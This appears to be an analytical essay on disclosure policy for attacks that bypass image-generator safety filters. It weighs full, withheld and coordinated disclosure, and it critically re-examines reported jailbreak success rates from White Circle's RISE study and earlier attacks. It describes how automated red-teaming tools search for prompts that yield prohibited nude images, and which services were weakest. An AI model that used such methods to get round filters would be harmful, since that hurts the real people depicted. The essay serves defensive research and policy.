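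Shevlane and Dafoe are themselves pessimistic for a different reason. They expect AI misuse to exploit social habits, which are harder to change than code. For instance, criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and people can't easily stop recognising each other by voice. This reasoning doesn't apply directly to an image filter, which is a technical safeguard, but it does apply to a harmful image once it has been made, because no software update will stop classmates or colleagues from sharing it.

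Their framework is also limited to deliberate misuse. They say that the wider benefits of open science may outweigh a loss of security, and that their analysis should be only one input to a decision.

### How filters differ from ordinary software

AI researchers have borrowed many of their arguments for openness from computer security. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 language model for fear of misuse. Two master's students at Brown University then built and released their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them told Shevlane and Dafoe that software researchers often delay publication by only about a month.

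A month can be enough to fix ordinary software. A programmer corrects the mistake, and the correction fully closes the hole and often installs automatically. Weaknesses that a model has learned from data are harder to fix because, as Lohn and Hoffman explain, there is rarely a single faulty line to correct. Developers may be able to retrain the model, but this can be expensive, make the model worse at its job, and leave it more exposed to another attack.

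Lohn and Hoffman give the example of image classifiers, which subtle patterns of noise can easily fool. The winning entry in a competition to fix this weakness needed extra training on more than a billion images. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 62%, and the attacks still worked more than half the time. A filter that checks finished pictures is also an image classifier, and a comparable loss of accuracy would make it block more harmless pictures or miss more prohibited ones. The figures are from 2022 or earlier and concern a different kind of attack, so they don't measure what today's filters could achieve. A hosted service can also add another check around a weak model. Lohn and Hoffman would call this a mitigation rather than a patch.

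Lohn and Hoffman use the same facts to argue for more disclosure, including working demonstrations of attacks. They reason that if the vendor can't fix a flaw, users need to know about it to protect themselves. A smartphone owner, for example, can turn off face recognition. But the user of an image generator may be the person the filter is supposed to restrain. The girl whose face he uploads is a third party who can't protect herself by changing a setting or installing a patch. Lohn and Hoffman's argument still holds for companies that build products on image generators, which might well want a working attack to test their own systems.

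They add that demonstrations are less risky in machine learning because the attacks tend to be unreliable in practice. A pattern painted on a missile launcher has to fool every frame of a surveillance video, and one failure gives the launcher away. Someone trying to get a prohibited picture faces the opposite situation, since one success is enough and a failure usually costs him only a little time. If each attempt had the 13% chance that White Circle measured, and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in 20 would be

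$$1 - 0.87^{20} \approx 0.94$$

Real attempts are not fully independent, and a hosted service may suspend a user who keeps trying. Even so, a success rate that looks low in a research paper can be enough for an abuser.

Some physical locks, like open-weight models, are hard to fix once they are in use. In 2003 a computer-security researcher published how to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key. He said there was no simple or completely effective remedy short of replacing the whole master-key system. Locksmiths, who had been quieter about such weaknesses, called him irresponsible.

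Publication is also irreversible, whereas a researcher who withholds a tool can still release it later. Ovadya and Whittlestone call this an "access ratchet" because people who have gained access to a technology generally can't be made to give it up. Their example of restraint is Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's facial expressions in video. Its inventors did not share the code, and three years later nobody had turned it into an easily usable product. The shortage of AI engineers may explain this equally well.

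Waiting also does harm, as Carlini argued about Glaze, because people go on relying on a protection that doesn't work. Ovadya and Whittlestone list several options between release and silence. A researcher could publish the result now and review every two months whether it is safe to release the code, or wait until somebody else has published the same method. She could also give the code only to applicants she has checked. In 2019 such checks often meant only a Google search, which Ovadya and Whittlestone considered error-prone.

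### Silence and negligent developers

Secrecy also benefits a developer who would rather not spend money on safeguards. White Circle later tested newer models from OpenAI and Google and found both "considerably easier" to get past than their predecessors, according to Watson. If White Circle had kept this to itself, outsiders might not have known the safeguards had weakened. Ovadya and Whittlestone raise a related worry, that restricting research concentrates power in the few groups that still have access to it.

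Putting pressure on developers requires evidence that their filters fail, but researchers can publish that evidence without the means of reproducing the failure. In January 2026 the social media company X restricted its chatbot Grok after reports that users could instruct it to sexualise pictures of women and children. The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) describes an outcry over those reports and an investigation by the regulator Ofcom, which continued after X announced the limits. The pressure came from what users were doing with Grok and did not require a research tool. But the example is awkward for supporters of withholding, because people had already been harmed by the time X acted.

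A developer can also dismiss a claim when the evidence is private, as Schneier says software companies once did. Independent testers could settle such disputes if they had access to both the model and the withheld method. White Circle wants independent testing to be compulsory. The British government has announced plans to let designated authorities test AI models, but those plans concern sexual images of children, and the IWF notes that companies have no legal duty to test their systems before release or share the results. A researcher who withholds an attack that produces fake sexual images of adults would still have to persuade the developer to listen.

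## The case for telling the developer first and publishing in part

Supporters of coordinated disclosure hope that warning the developer privately will get the weakness fixed, as publicity would, without a period when it is public but unfixed. When the embargo ends, the researcher can still leave out whatever would help abusers most.

The practice of telling the developer first and publishing in part comes from software security, where it is decades old. Much of the dispute is about whether a process designed to fix programming mistakes suits safeguards that a model has learned from data.

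### How software companies handle a report

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's adviser on computer security, sets out the basic process in its *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, a guide for organisations that don't yet have a disclosure process. Someone who finds a weakness reports it, ideally through a secure web form. The report has to identify the product, describe the weakness and give the steps to reproduce it, along with any demonstration code.

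The organisation replies, thanks the finder and passes the report to the team responsible for the product. That team follows the steps in the report to confirm the weakness, rates its severity and repairs it. The finder may then test the repair. Under the toolkit's model policy, the organisation promises to reply within 5 working days and aims to assess the report within 10. Once the organisation has fixed the problem, the finder can ask to publish.

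The NCSC tells organisations that they needn't commit to a timescale, and they can close a report by saying that it was useful but that no repair will follow. A finder who always waited for the repair might therefore never publish. An embargo with a fixed end solves this problem, though its length varies. Carlini's team gave OpenAI 90 days, while Mindgard published 22 days after its report. The deadline also creates a threat of publication, which Schneier thinks makes companies take private warnings seriously.

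An embargo is risky because someone else may already be exploiting the weakness while the researcher waits. *Vulnerability disclosure grace period needs to be short, too short for patches*, from CERIAS, a security research centre at Purdue University, calls this one of the most convincing arguments for full disclosure. It also points out that the argument rests on the possibility that others could have found the weakness, since one person did. The case for waiting depends heavily on how often others actually have.

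Some weaknesses affect several companies at once, and the person who finds one may not know every company affected. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has received reports of such weaknesses, coordinated repairs among the affected companies and published advisories afterwards. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) consider this arrangement an important safeguard because no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely, and they want something similar for AI. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for their developers.

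### Adapting the process to AI safeguards

In September 2025 the NCSC and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, examined how far this process could help with safeguard bypasses, which are ways to make a model do what its safeguards should prevent. AISI's *From bugs to bypasses* presents the work as adapting software practice. Rowe writes in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers* that the two agencies considered bounty programmes, which reward people for reports, and disclosure programmes, which give them a way to report. Their advice draws partly on AISI's experience helping to judge a public contest in attacking AI systems.

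Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* lists the main recommendations. A developer should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders to look for more. It should also define clearly what counts as a success and make reports easy to track and reproduce. Reproducibility matters a great deal for image generators because they start from random noise, so the same prompt can produce a prohibited picture once and a harmless one the next time. A developer who tries a reported prompt only once may wrongly conclude that there is no problem.

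The agencies warned that sorting through reports could be expensive and that running a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. They also left several questions open, including how developers should repair the weaknesses, how to judge severity without knowing where a model will be used, and how public the programmes should be. Their support is a reason to try coordinated disclosure for AI safeguards, but it doesn't show that the approach works.

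Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee (2024), in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, start with what counts as a weakness. In software security, a vulnerability is something an attacker can exploit to damage a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A nude picture that gets past a filter may not damage any of these. Cattell and colleagues therefore propose the broader term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour that falls outside what the developer has said the model is for.

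This requires the developer to put its intentions in writing. One of their examples is a promise that a text-to-image system's pictures will be "safe for work, safe for children, and free of demographic bias". If a company publishes that promise, a researcher who gets a sexual picture from the system can hold the company to it. The promise applies to the whole system, including its filters, so the company has still kept it if the generator makes a nude picture and a reliable image check blocks it.

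This scheme's obvious weakness is that developers can promise very little. Cattell and colleagues would let them declare known problems out of scope if they can't or won't fix them in the next year. A "common use" rule partly makes up for this by bringing any widespread use of a model into scope, even if the developer never planned for it. If many people used an image generator to edit photographs of real people, for example, its developer would have to accept reports about that use.

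Under their process, the finder submits the inputs and the unwanted outputs. The developer checks that the evidence matches the claim, then decides whether the behaviour breaks its stated promise. It may reject a report on statistical grounds, since every model makes some mistakes and a finder can pick out the worst. But Cattell and colleagues accept that some outputs are intolerable even once, and a sexual image of a child is surely one of them.

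If the developer rejects a report, the finder can appeal to an independent panel, which may look at the developer's confidential data. In ordinary software disclosure, the finder's only option at that point is often to go public. If the developer accepts a report, the system stores the examples and retests them periodically, because a later version of the model may bring the flaw back. Retesting might have given early warning of the decline that White Circle reported in newer models.

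There is little evidence so far of how well the scheme works. In AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration*, one of its designers explains that the paper doesn't discuss drawbacks "mostly because it's untested". The organisers tried parts of the scheme in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacking conference, where they invited hackers to find flaws in the language model OLMo. *To Err is AI* (2024) describes technical, legal and ethical difficulties in that trial, though an image generator might present different ones.

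Other proposals deal with flaws that many products share. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* traces one of these proposals to a 2024 workshop where participants called for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at AI companies and better ways to share reports. Longpre and colleagues (2025) argued for these measures in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. *FLARE-AI* (2026) introduced a reporting system that puts part of the plan into practice. Anyone can fill in a web form, and the system produces a machine-readable report and sends it to developers, sites that distribute models, or CERT/CC. Staff at CERT/CC can then contact every company they think the flaw affects.

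Publishing in part could be particularly useful for open-weight image models, because many products may use the same files. A researcher who finds that a concept-removal method fails can write to its inventors, but she has no list of the companies that have adopted it.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up a clearinghouse that grades reports by a common standard, warns all affected developers at the same time and publishes how long each one takes to respond. FLARE-AI is a step towards this, but they say it is at an early stage and depends on developers choosing to take part. Many developers still offer no suitable channel for reports about safeguards.

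### Which parts to publish

The developer needs enough detail to reproduce the problem, but the public may not need that much. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that researchers keep harmful outputs and full prompts confidential, and publish a high-level account once the developer has fixed the weakness or the embargo has expired. They are mainly worried about weapons and cyberattacks, but the same approach could work for images. Researchers can also divide the material more finely, as the table shows.

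| Part of a release | Use to a defender | Use to an abuser |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | A reason to distrust a filter or add another one | A target to try, and sometimes the whole method |
| Measurements | A way to judge how serious the weakness is and whether a repair has helped | A guide to the weakest service |
| Scoring criteria | The means to interpret the measurements and repeat the count | Usually very little |
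| Code | A way to test other systems, and to test again after a repair | A tool that may need little skill |
| Working prompts | Cases to block and to keep for later tests | Prohibited images straight away, until somebody blocks the prompts |
| Images | Proof of the failure, and examples for improving an image check | No method, but possibly an image that injures the person shown |

Researchers rarely have a good reason to hold back the scoring criteria. Readers need them to interpret a success rate, and a written definition of nudity doesn't help anyone get past a filter. A partial release with the finding, the measurements and the criteria would serve most readers who only want to know whether they can rely on a safeguard.

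Attack prompts can go out of date sooner than the code that finds them. A hosted service can block a list of prompts, which makes the list much less useful to an abuser, but code that searches for new prompts may remain useful unless the fix blocks the whole method. A researcher might therefore release some of the old prompts after a successful fix and keep the search code private. This reasoning does not apply to open-weight models, because the old prompts continue to work on every copy people have already downloaded.

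A fake sexual picture of a real person is itself harmful, unlike the demonstration code in a software advisory, which does harm only when someone uses it. Publishing the picture in a paper would spread that harm further, whether or not readers learn how to make another. Even a confidential report may have to omit images that are illegal to possess.

Schneier (2000), in his security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, also distinguished between announcing a weakness and releasing a tool that exploits it. He thought that announcing a weakness raises the risk, but that the number of people able to exploit it grows much faster once somebody releases an automatic tool. He supported publishing vulnerabilities but wrote that people who build attack tools should be liable for what they do. That would be a heavy burden on researchers whose tools are mainly meant for testing.

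AI may also have made published code riskier. Kevin Curran, a professor of cyber security whom Rowe quotes, warns that generative AI can quickly turn demonstration code for ordinary software flaws into working attack tools. If it can do the same with code for attacking filters, even incomplete code could help people who couldn't have finished it themselves.

Partial publication also prevents honest readers from fully checking the result or running the attack against their own products. Sharing the withheld parts with vetted applicants or through a trusted body such as CERT/CC would help, but somebody has to decide who qualifies.

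### The objection that AI flaws need a different process

Specialists disagree about how much the software disclosure process has to change for AI. The Stanford working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* recommends applying existing disclosure policies to AI, since many organisations that adopt it are unaware of its weaknesses. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published Lohn and Hoffman's report, accepts the comparison with software but thinks some practices must adapt. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue in their position paper *Mind the Gap* (not the attack paper of the same name) that adapting existing processes to AI security is "doomed to fail".

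Like Lohn and Hoffman, they think AI weaknesses are harder to repair than mistakes in code. They add that an attacker may have hundreds of ways to alter an input, so if a developer blocks one, the others may still work. Defences for large models are also immature, and researchers find it hard to test whether a new defence works.

An embargo is meant to give the developer time to fix the flaw. If no fix is possible, it only delays publication. Bieringer and colleagues regard responsible disclosure in such cases as an open question.

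They also expect it to be hard to decide who should act, because a fault may come from the training data, from weights another company supplied, or from the surrounding code. Companies already tend to assume that security is somebody else's job. If an image product combines one company's model with another's filter, each company could plausibly blame the other for a prohibited picture.

They also object that developers often keep their models and data confidential, so outsiders can't easily verify a reported flaw. They add that software companies handle serious cases slowly, with engineers, lawyers and press officers all involved. If every successful prompt led to a report, a company that worked this way would soon fall behind.

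Better organisation is part of the answer. Standard reports and automatic checks would reduce the work, and an independent panel could examine confidential evidence. *Mind the Gap* itself recommends machine-readable reports and an independent body to receive them, so its proposals on these points are close to those of Cattell and colleagues and of Barton-Cooper and Gleave.

For flaws that still cannot be fixed, Bieringer and colleagues suggest "disclosure datasets", collections of harmful inputs that organisations share in batches. This spreads the work of preparing examples, and waiting to publish a batch gives a developer time to strengthen its system. Developers use many examples to improve a defence instead of treating every report as a separate bug. Because publication is still delayed, the plan looks more like an adaptation of coordinated disclosure than a reason to abandon it.

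Google argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong answer to jailbreaks (bypasses of a language model's safeguards) because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. The best direct reply comes from Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who argue that some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing only a few examples. If they are right, a report about one successful prompt can lead to a repair that also stops many related prompts.

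That work is about language models, and image filters may not respond as well. But the operator of a hosted image service can also inspect the finished picture. Many different prompts may produce the same kind of nude picture, and a better image check could stop those pictures without recognising each prompt. Image checks have their own weaknesses, so this would not be a complete fix.

An incomplete repair can still be worthwhile. If a repair cut the success rate of White Circle's method from 13% to 1%, the chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts would fall from 94% to about 18%.

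A patient abuser could keep going, but the service would have more time to notice and close the account. This reply works only for hosted services. The objection in *Mind the Gap* is largely correct for copies of an open-weight model already in circulation.

### A worked comparison

Schneier calls the time during which people can exploit a weakness the "window of exposure". He measures the danger by the area under a curve of risk over time. Keeping information private may lower the curve, and a quick repair shortens it. He is sceptical of relying on either, because nobody can ensure that others will stay silent or that a company will act.

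The comparison of publication with silence also works for private notice. Each choice leads to $a \times T$ prohibited images, where $a$ is the number made per day and $T$ is the number of days the weakness stays open.

All the figures below are invented. They describe a weakness in a hosted service.

| Choice | Images a day | Days | Total images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
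| Publication at once | 30 | 60 | 1,800 |
| Private notice and a lasting fix | 10 | 45 | 450 |

Publication triples daily misuse, but the misuse lasts only a fifth as long, so publishing does less harm overall than staying silent. Telling the developer privately first does even less harm, because the developer fixes the filter before the public learns of the weakness.

The last row assumes that the developer acts. Suppose instead that it ignores the report, the researcher publishes everything after 90 days, and the repair takes another 60. The total is then 10 × 90 + 30 × 60 = 2,700 images, which is 900 more than if she had published at once. If $p$ is the chance of a lasting fix within 45 days, and the developer otherwise does nothing until publication, private notice is better on average when

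$$450p + 2{,}700(1-p) < 1{,}800$$

This is true when $p$ is above 40%. On these figures, a researcher who thinks the developer is less than 40% likely to respond would do better to publish immediately.

The answer changes if many abusers already know about the weakness. With 25 images a day before publication instead of 10, a successful private report leads to 1,125 images and a failed one to 4,050. Immediate publication still leads to 1,800, so $p$ must now exceed about 77%. Waiting therefore does more harm if others have already found the flaw, which is the worry that CERIAS discusses.

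Partial publication could reduce the harm from a failed embargo. Suppose the researcher releases the finding and measurements after 90 days but withholds the code and prompts, so misuse rises only to 15 images a day. If the developer still takes 60 days to repair the filter, the total is 10 × 90 + 15 × 60 = 1,800 images, no worse than publishing everything at the start. But a developer may find it easier to dismiss a report without a public demonstration. If the repair takes 120 days as a result, the total is again 2,700, the same as for full release after the embargo.

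For an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, $T$ does not shrink. Over the same 300 days, silence leads to 3,000 images and full publication to 9,000. Publication could still lead to better safeguards in later models, but those would have to prevent more than 6,000 images to make up the difference. A private report might help the developer of the next model without increasing misuse of the current one, but companies already using the current model wouldn't hear about the weakness.

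These sums give every image equal weight, but a sexual picture of a real child is more harmful than a gory picture of an imaginary battle, so a smaller total could still be the worse outcome. The sums also leave out any misuse that continues after a repair. If 2 images a day still got through after the 45-day fix, the total over 300 days would be 960 instead of 450.

The count for a single weakness also leaves out deterrence. A developer that expects researchers to publish its failures may test its filters more carefully before release, and an abuser who expects to lose his account may not try to bypass them. Over several years, both effects could matter more than the timing of one paper.

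Supporters of full publication generally expect the daily rate of misuse, $a$, to rise only a little, because abusers have other methods, and the time to a fix, $T$, to fall sharply under public pressure. Supporters of withholding expect $a$ to rise a lot and $T$ to fall little or not at all. People who favour private notice think a developer can reduce $T$ before publication increases $a$. The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would provide data on $T$ by publishing how long developers take to fix reported weaknesses. The rate of misuse is harder to measure, because a prohibited image seldom shows which weakness its maker used or where they learned about it.

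## How far the reported success rates can be trusted

People on every side of this dispute cite attack success rates. A high rate suggests that the filter needs work and that the tool that bypassed it would be dangerous if misused. Both conclusions depend on an accurate count of successful attacks.

Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues (2026) give good reasons in *RISE* to doubt many of the reported success rates. They work for White Circle, whose automated red-teaming tool, also called RISE, produced the company's 13% success rate against image generators. The press covered the paper mainly for that number, but much of the paper is about measurement. The researchers labelled about 1,300 generated images by hand, compared the labels with the verdicts of automatic judges, and re-tested several older attacks with stricter counting.

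### Automatic judges and human labels

The annotators gave each image one of three labels: weak or no violation, borderline, or explicit. Only "explicit" counted as a success. A looser definition would have raised every rate in the paper.

The main comparisons concern female nudity, partly because people agree about it more readily than about violence or hate, though they still don't agree very well. Kharlapenko and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if annotators agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. For nudity, it was between 0.46 and 0.57, depending on the image generator. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agree 75% of the time. On DALL·E 3 images in other categories, kappa ranged from 0.24 for hate to 0.38 for self-injury. Annotators may disagree, for instance, about whether a red liquid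 is blood.

Precision and recall measure how well an automatic judge matches the human labels. Precision is the share of flagged images that break the rules, and recall is the share of rule-breaking images that the judge flags.

The table shows both numbers for nudity on DALL·E 3. Earlier researchers commonly used the first four judges. For the fifth, Kharlapenko and colleagues gave a Google model strict written criteria. The last column shows what each judge would report if 10% of the images truly broke the rules.

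| Judge | Precision | Recall | Reported rate when the truth is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.67 | 0.08 | 1.2% |
| CLIP-NSFW | 0.25 | 0.11 | 4.4% |
| Q16-CLIP | 0.27 | 0.57 | 21.1% |
| InternVL2 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 22.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.67 | 0.70 | 10.4% |

To see where the last column comes from, take 1,000 images with 100 true violations. NudeNet catches 8 of the 100. Only 67% of its flags are correct, so it must have flagged about 12 images altogether, and a researcher who relied on it would report a rate of 1.2%. InternVL2 catches 79 violations but flags about 226 images, so the same set would yield a rate of 22.6%. In general,

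$$\text{reported rate} = \text{true rate} \times \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{precision}}$$

Gemini gets close to the truth because its mistakes nearly cancel out. It misses 30 violations and wrongly flags about 34 other images.

This calculation assumes that a judge's precision stays the same across image sets, which may not be true. People had marked 53 of the 189 images in the DALL·E 3 set (28%) as explicit. If violations are rarer, the judge has more harmless images to get wrong. The published figures imply that InternVL2 wrongly flagged about 78 of the other 136 images. At that error rate, it would flag nearly 600 of the 1,000 images if 900 were harmless, instead of 226. But Kharlapenko and colleagues had chosen many of the images because their automatic scores were high or close to the borderline, so typical harmless images would probably cause fewer false alarms. InternVL2 overcounts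 on either assumption, but the exact amount is unknown. NudeNet's precision is also uncertain, because it seems to have flagged only six of the 189 images, four of them correctly.

A judge's error rates also vary between services. On a commercial generator that RISE defeated much more easily than DALL·E 3, NudeNet had a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.55. If 10% of the images from each generator broke the rules, NudeNet would flag 6.3% of the first generator's images and 1.2% of DALL·E 3's, a fivefold difference even though the true rates are equal. One likely reason is that a well-protected service has already blocked the images that a simple detector can recognise, so the remaining violations are those that such detectors miss.

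These errors matter for much of the earlier research, including the Ring-A-Bell experiments, which also relied on an automatic detector to count nudity. The earlier rates weren't necessarily all too high, since a detector like NudeNet would make an attack look less successful than it was.

Newer judges are better, but researchers still have to check them. *Red-Teaming NSFW Image Classifiers as Text-to-Image Safeguards* reports that classifiers such as GPT-4o and Gemini misclassified between 4.1% and 36% of nude and sexual images in an artificial data set. Some commercial models also refuse to judge images, as GPT-4.1 did for 242 of the 582 labelled images that Kharlapenko and colleagues gave it.

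Even with a good judge, the reported success rate depends heavily on the cut-off the researcher chooses. Gemini scores each image from 0 to 1, and Kharlapenko and colleagues counted 0.7 or more as a violation. On a slightly different set of DALL·E 3 images, raising the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.8 reduced Gemini's recall from 0.77 to 0.09. People had marked 30% of those images as explicit. Gemini's scores would have given a rate of about 39% at 0.7 and 3% at 0.8.

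### Counting prompts and counting pictures

Because the same prompt can give different pictures, researchers often try each prompt several times and call it successful if any of the pictures breaks the rules. Suppose that each picture has a 5% chance of doing so, and that the draws are independent. With three pictures per prompt, the success rate becomes

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$$

The reported rate has risen from 5% to about 14%, even though the model and its filter are the same. If the draws are not independent, the increase is smaller. In the extreme case, where a given prompt either always works or never does, the rate stays at 5%.

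White Circle's 13% is the share of prompts for which at least one of three pictures from DALL·E 3 showed explicit nudity. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026) and Watson both describe it as a share of attempts, which a reader could easily take to mean single pictures.

If draws are independent, a success rate of 13.3% of prompts corresponds to about 4.7% of pictures. An abuser who generated 20 pictures would have a 94% chance of at least one success if the rate per picture were 13.3%, and still about 61% if it were 4.7%. At the lower rate, he would need roughly 60 pictures to reach 94%, which would give the service more failed requests from which to detect him.

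Both ways of counting are valid, but comparing a rate per prompt with a rate per picture can be misleading. The rate per prompt helps identify which prompts can ever get through, while the rate per picture is closer to what one request will produce.

### Earlier attacks tested again

Kharlapenko and colleagues re-tested attacks whose inventors had reported success against DALL·E 3. One of these, RPG-RT, had a published success rate of 31.33%. They ran its public code with 33 starting prompts and 30 queries for each. NudeNet counted 17 of the 33 prompts as successful (52%). Gemini, with the stricter criteria, found three violations among the 990 queries (0.3%).

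Comparing 52% with 0.3% exaggerates the fall, because the first is a percentage of prompts and the second is a percentage of individual queries. The three violations came from at most three of the 33 prompts, or 9%. That is still a very large drop from 17 prompts, and most of the claimed successes were evidently not violations under the stricter criteria.

Many attack tools also use a judge's score to learn which attempts to build on, so a tool with an easily fooled judge can learn to fool the judge instead of producing prohibited pictures. One attack, Curiosity-driven red-teaming, succeeded 100% of the time according to the detector it had trained against and 0% according to Gemini. Giving the tools a better judge improved them but did not make them reliable. RPG-RT's success rate on DALL·E 3 rose from 0.3% to 1.7%.

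Three other attacks (SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt) scored 0% on DALL·E 3 when people checked the pictures. Kharlapenko and colleagues had first run them against the older open models that their inventors used:

| Attack | Published rate, open model | Re-test, open model | Re-test, DALL·E 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| PGJ | 100% | 96% | 0% |
| MACPrompt | 96% | 92% | 0% |

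The attacks' own judges also found no successes on DALL·E 3, so bad judging doesn't explain these zeros. The attacks work on open models but fail against this hosted service. OpenAI may have strengthened its safeguards since the original tests, and Kharlapenko and colleagues say that companies often block prompts that used to work. If so, a zero in 2026 doesn't show that an earlier claim was false at the time. Kharlapenko and colleagues list SneakyPrompt among the attacks with no published rate for DALL·E 3, so its zero doesn't contradict an earlier claim.

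The highest success rate cited by Kharlapenko and colleagues is 85.71%, claimed for an attack called FGPI on DALL·E 3. FGPI's inventors had not released their code, so Kharlapenko's team built their own version and tested it on an open model behind a filter. A local judge classified 55 of 75 prompts as successes, while Gemini classified five. Those five were 6.7% of the prompts, but only 2.9% of the pictures were violations, so counting by prompt rather than by picture more than doubled the rate. These results cast doubt on the original claim but don't refute it, because they come from a different image model and a reconstruction of the attack.

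They found that an attack's success against a weak filter is a poor predictor of its success against a strong one. Their version of FGPI, trained with the better judge, produced violations in 8.3% of pictures when the image model had a lenient filter and in none when the same model had a strict one. The Curiosity-driven attack's rate fell from 13% to zero in the same comparison. A company that runs an open model with little protection should therefore take high published rates seriously, even if the same attacks no longer work on ChatGPT.

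### RISE's own success rates

RISE succeeded against current commercial models, including Google's Nano Banana 2. The table gives the share of prompts that produced at least one explicit nude picture in three tries, first by Gemini's count and then after a human check.

| Image generator | Gemini's count | After human check |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 15.8% | 9.5% |
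| GPT-Image-2 | 5.1% | 3.3% |

These results come from a second stage, after RISE had already searched for weaknesses, so they apply to an attacker who has done that preparatory work. During the search, the human-verified rates were lower, at 5.2%, 5.7% and 1.5%. The abstract's "up to 13%" is the best result on DALL·E 3, the oldest of the three models, and the rate for GPT-Image-2 was a quarter of that.

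The human check removed 45% of the apparent successes on DALL·E 3, although Kharlapenko and colleagues had chosen and instructed their automatic judge, Gemini, with some care. Researchers who rely on an automatic judge without such a check could easily report success rates twice as high as they should. But the human-verified rates may be too low, because the check seems to have covered only what Gemini had flagged, which would leave out any violations it missed.

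Kharlapenko and colleagues give no margins of error for these rates. The second stage used 1,500 queries for each generator, or about 500 prompts. If the prompts were independent, a 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 10.6% to 16.6% for DALL·E 3 and from 2.0% to 5.2% for GPT-Image-2. The real uncertainty is greater because the prompts came from a handful of related approaches. DALL·E 3's rate is probably higher than GPT-Image-2's, but the order of DALL·E 3 and Nano Banana 2 is less certain.

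The 3.3% for GPT-Image-2 is a share of prompts, and it corresponds to about 1.1% of pictures if the draws are independent. That is close to the 0.9% of pictures in OpenAI's own test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, which is from the same generation of models, so the two results don't obviously contradict each other. The similarity may be a coincidence, though, because the tests used different prompts and OpenAI's covered every kind of prohibited content.

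RISE also produced images of violence, hate, self-injury and suicide. Gemini flagged so many of these that Kharlapenko and colleagues did not check them all. They usually multiplied the rate at which Gemini flagged images by its precision on a smaller labelled sample. For graphic violence on Nano Banana 2, the rate was 54.9% and the precision 0.38, giving an adjusted rate of 20.9%.

That correction is sensible but rough. It removes false alarms without adding back the violations that Gemini missed, and it applies a precision measured per image to a success rate counted per prompt. In some cases the precision came from 30 images labelled by one person. The corrected rates ranged from 0.9% for self-injury on DALL·E 3, where people checked every success, to 47.0% for self-injury on Nano Banana 2. Most were higher than the nudity rate for the same generator. The 13% that newspapers repeated is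 therefore far from the worst result in the paper, although it is among the better supported.

### Figures for newer models

The published figures from White Circle's later tests of newer OpenAI and Google models are third-hand. EURweb's *OpenAI, Google AI Image Tools Fail Nudity Safety Tests*, which relies on a report by Startup Fortune, gives success rates of 20.7% for Nano Banana 2.1 and 7.8% for GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, more than double the 9.5% and 3.3% it gives for the previous models. The result for Flare doesn't necessarily apply to Sunburst, OpenAI's other Images 2.5 model.

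The size of the increase depends on who judged the new pictures. The older figures, 9.5% and 3.3%, are human-verified. EURweb describes the new test's criteria as calibrated against human reviewers, which could mean either that people checked the successes or that only an automatic judge did. If only an automatic judge did, the new rates should be compared with Gemini's earlier figures of 15.8% and 5.1%. The rates would then have risen by about a third for Google's model and about half for OpenAI's, which is still a decline in safety but a much smaller one than the published comparison suggests.

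OpenAI's test found no significant difference between Flare and Images 2.0. Both companies could be right, because OpenAI tried a list of prompts covering many subjects, whereas RISE searches for whatever will produce nudity. A filter can block the prompts on a fixed list well while becoming easier for a search to defeat. Whether the newer models' results mean that earlier repairs failed is a separate question.

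### White Circle's interest in the results

White Circle has a commercial interest in these findings. Its *AI Safety for Creative Tools* advertises stress tests for image generators and other creative software, and SiliconANGLE (2026) describes the company's product for monitoring the inputs and outputs of AI models. That business benefits from evidence that developers' own safeguards fail, and would benefit from the compulsory independent tests that White Circle wants governments to introduce. But *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's backers include leaders from OpenAI and Google's DeepMind, whose companies did poorly in the study.

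The paper was a preprint when the press reported it in September and October 2026. White Circle's own team labelled the images, so the people who built the tool also decided when it had succeeded. The labellers had only minimal guidance and no detailed examples. The team also rebuilt several rival attacks, which it had little incentive to make work as well as possible. Kharlapenko and colleagues acknowledge that their versions may not perform as well as the originals, some of which depended on private data or carefully selected prompts. They had to replace parts of PGJ and MACPrompt because the language models that originally helped to write the prompts now refuse to do so.

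The close match between the old and new rates on open models suggests that the re-tests of SneakyPrompt, PGJ and MACPrompt were competent. Other researchers can easily check the finding that older judges fail on hard images, since they need only a set of pictures and people to label them. Six other AI models agreed with Gemini on 75% to 84% of the 582 labelled images, so the strict criteria were not unique to one judge. An independent test is most needed for the claim that RISE does much better than its rivals, because White Circle controlled both sides of the comparison.

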